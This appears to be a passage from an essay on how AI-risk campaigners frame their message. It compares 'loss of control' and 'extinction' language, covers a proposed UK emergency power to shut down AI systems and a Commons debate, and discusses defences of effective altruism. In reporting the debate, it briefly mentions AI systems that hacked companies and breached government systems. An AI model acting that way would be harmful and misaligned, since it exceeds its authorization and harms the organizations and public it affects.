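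Official documents favor narrower terms for another reason. The House of Lords Library, which prepares briefings for peers, writes of "loss of control" over autonomous AI, a phrase that describes something going wrong without predicting how it ends. The Library also notes that experts are uncertain how likely such a loss is. García Martínez uses the same phrase and cites a British cabinet minister who said in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

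Legislation needs still more precise terms. In March 2026 Sobel proposed an amendment, written with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. It defines an emergency as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life. The change of vocabulary has a practical purpose, because a power that a minister could use only when extinction was imminent would come too late to help. The change is also hard to call concealment, since Sobel's allies talk openly about extinction in the same building.

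On November 19, the Welsh MP Ben Lake led the first debate in the House of Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, and he favored yet another term. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reported that he wanted Britain to restrict "runaway machine intelligence". Lake mentioned AI systems that had hacked companies and breached government systems, and passed on a former Anthropic engineer's warning that superintelligent AI could pose an "existential threat" within this decade. He also said that "we owe it to future generations to act while we still can".

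Lake's remarks suggest that "existential" is still an ordinary word in British politics. The remark about future generations is close in spirit to longtermism, but politicians say much the same about public debt and the climate, and people can understand it without knowing the philosophical term.

The main evidence for messages about jobs and children is still the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which those themes beat existential risk. No group seems to have published a count of legislators it won over with such messages. That may be because fewer groups have tried them, or because groups that choose a softer message have less reason to write about it. Campaigners who talk about jobs to reduce the risk of extinction make the tactic less effective if they announce it, whereas those who win signatures for the word "extinction" have a success to report to donors. Published reports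 therefore probably overstate how well plain speech works compared with the alternatives.

### People who defend effective altruism by name

Abi Olvera prefers to speak up for effective altruism (EA) and play down extinction. During a diplomatic assignment in West Africa, Olvera was inspired by a book about the movement to go to its 2017 conference in California, and later worked on AI policy. Olvera's essay appeared in October 2026, a few weeks after the Trump administration began attacking EA. Olvera thought too much of the movement was staying silent.

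Olvera's defense is mostly a list of results. Effective altruists funded the final trial of a malaria vaccine, helped get lead out of paint and turmeric, and supported bans on the pesticides that people in poor farming countries often use to kill themselves. Coefficient Giving was the first big funder of the American movement to build more housing. Olvera grants that the same habit of calculation leads to odd-sounding research, such as on how much insects feel, but points out that universities study strange things too.

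Olvera then separates this record from the "doomers", people who think AI is more than 50% likely to wipe out all of humanity. In Olvera's experience they are a loud minority, and most people in AI safety work on things like computer chips, cybersecurity and export controls. The description of this work is believable, but the essay gives no figures for how many people hold each view. The 50% threshold also leaves out a large group of people with lower estimates. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could still sign the 2023 statement with complete conviction and might support drastic measures.

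Olvera makes a more serious charge about honesty, believing after many conversations that more of the doomers privately see a real but smaller chance of disaster and "convey certainty to spur action". Soares makes nearly the opposite complaint, that people in AI policy privately see a large danger and present it as a small one. Both may be right about the people they know. An anonymous survey could check by asking advocates what probability they believe and what probability they state in public, but for now each claim rests on one person's impressions.

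Many of the people Olvera describes "would rather not be called 'AI safety'" either. If so, some of those who switched labels are already tired of the new one. "AI safety" had no connection with a convicted fraudster when people adopted it, but it has gained its own opponents as the field has grown. A new name seems to offer limited protection once the people using it start to threaten other people's plans.

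MacAskill defended EA for a different reason in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025). He noted that some people now see it as a legacy movement that will fade as AI safety grows, while others want it to return to global health and animal welfare. He wanted effective altruists to help with the whole transition to a society with artificial general intelligence, including neglected problems such as the welfare of AI systems and extreme concentrations of human power. On this view, EA is still useful because its methods can find problems that a field devoted to AI safety would overlook.

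MacAskill also complained that much of EA had adopted a "PR mentality" after FTX. The complaint is awkward coming from him, given what Torres alleges about the publicity budget for his own book. But his reason for keeping the name doesn't depend on its popularity. He worries that people who stop calling themselves effective altruists may also stop asking which problems deserve their effort, and *The soul of EA is in trouble* expresses a similar fear. Peter Singer's reply to the Pentagon, like Olvera's essay, relied more on the lives that charities have saved. That gives people who dislike the movement's influence over AI policy little reason to change their minds.

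### Extinction and effective altruism are separate choices

Arguments about "softening the message" often treat these people as points on one line from blunt to cautious. But an advocate has to decide whether to mention extinction and, separately, whether to mention EA or longtermism. Together the two decisions produce four positions:

| | Defends EA or longtermism by name | Leaves them out or rejects them |
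|---|---|---|
| **Speaks of extinction** | MacAskill; Coefficient Giving, when it writes for effective altruists | Center for AI Safety; Soares and MIRI; ControlAI |
| **Puts other dangers first** | Olvera; Singer | LawAI; Trippenbach and colleagues |

The placements describe what people emphasize in public. Olvera does not deny that AI could be very dangerous, and Trippenbach and his colleagues hope that messages about jobs will also help prevent a catastrophe. MacAskill belongs in the first cell because of his work as a whole, even though he disliked the book.

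The best-known public campaigns about extinction are in the upper right. They only need listeners to believe that the danger is real, and a speaker who was never part of EA, like Hinton, would not be hiding anything by leaving it out. Hendrycks is an example of how different the two choices can be. He organized the most famous warning of extinction and later published an attack on the utilitarian thinking he sees in effective altruism and at AI companies.

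Leaving EA out is more delicate for an advocate who belongs to it. Judging by García Martínez's reports, a legislator will probably rarely ask, so the advocate usually doesn't need to bring it up in a 45-minute briefing about AI. If the legislator does ask, the Anthropic episode suggests that a vague answer can cause more trouble than the connection itself.

Coefficient Giving also has to address several audiences at once, and it has described the danger more starkly on LessWrong than on its own site. Hostile journalists read LessWrong, though few officials do. García Martínez advises campaigners not to change their message to please a particular party or person, because the inconsistency will become obvious and they will lose that person's trust.
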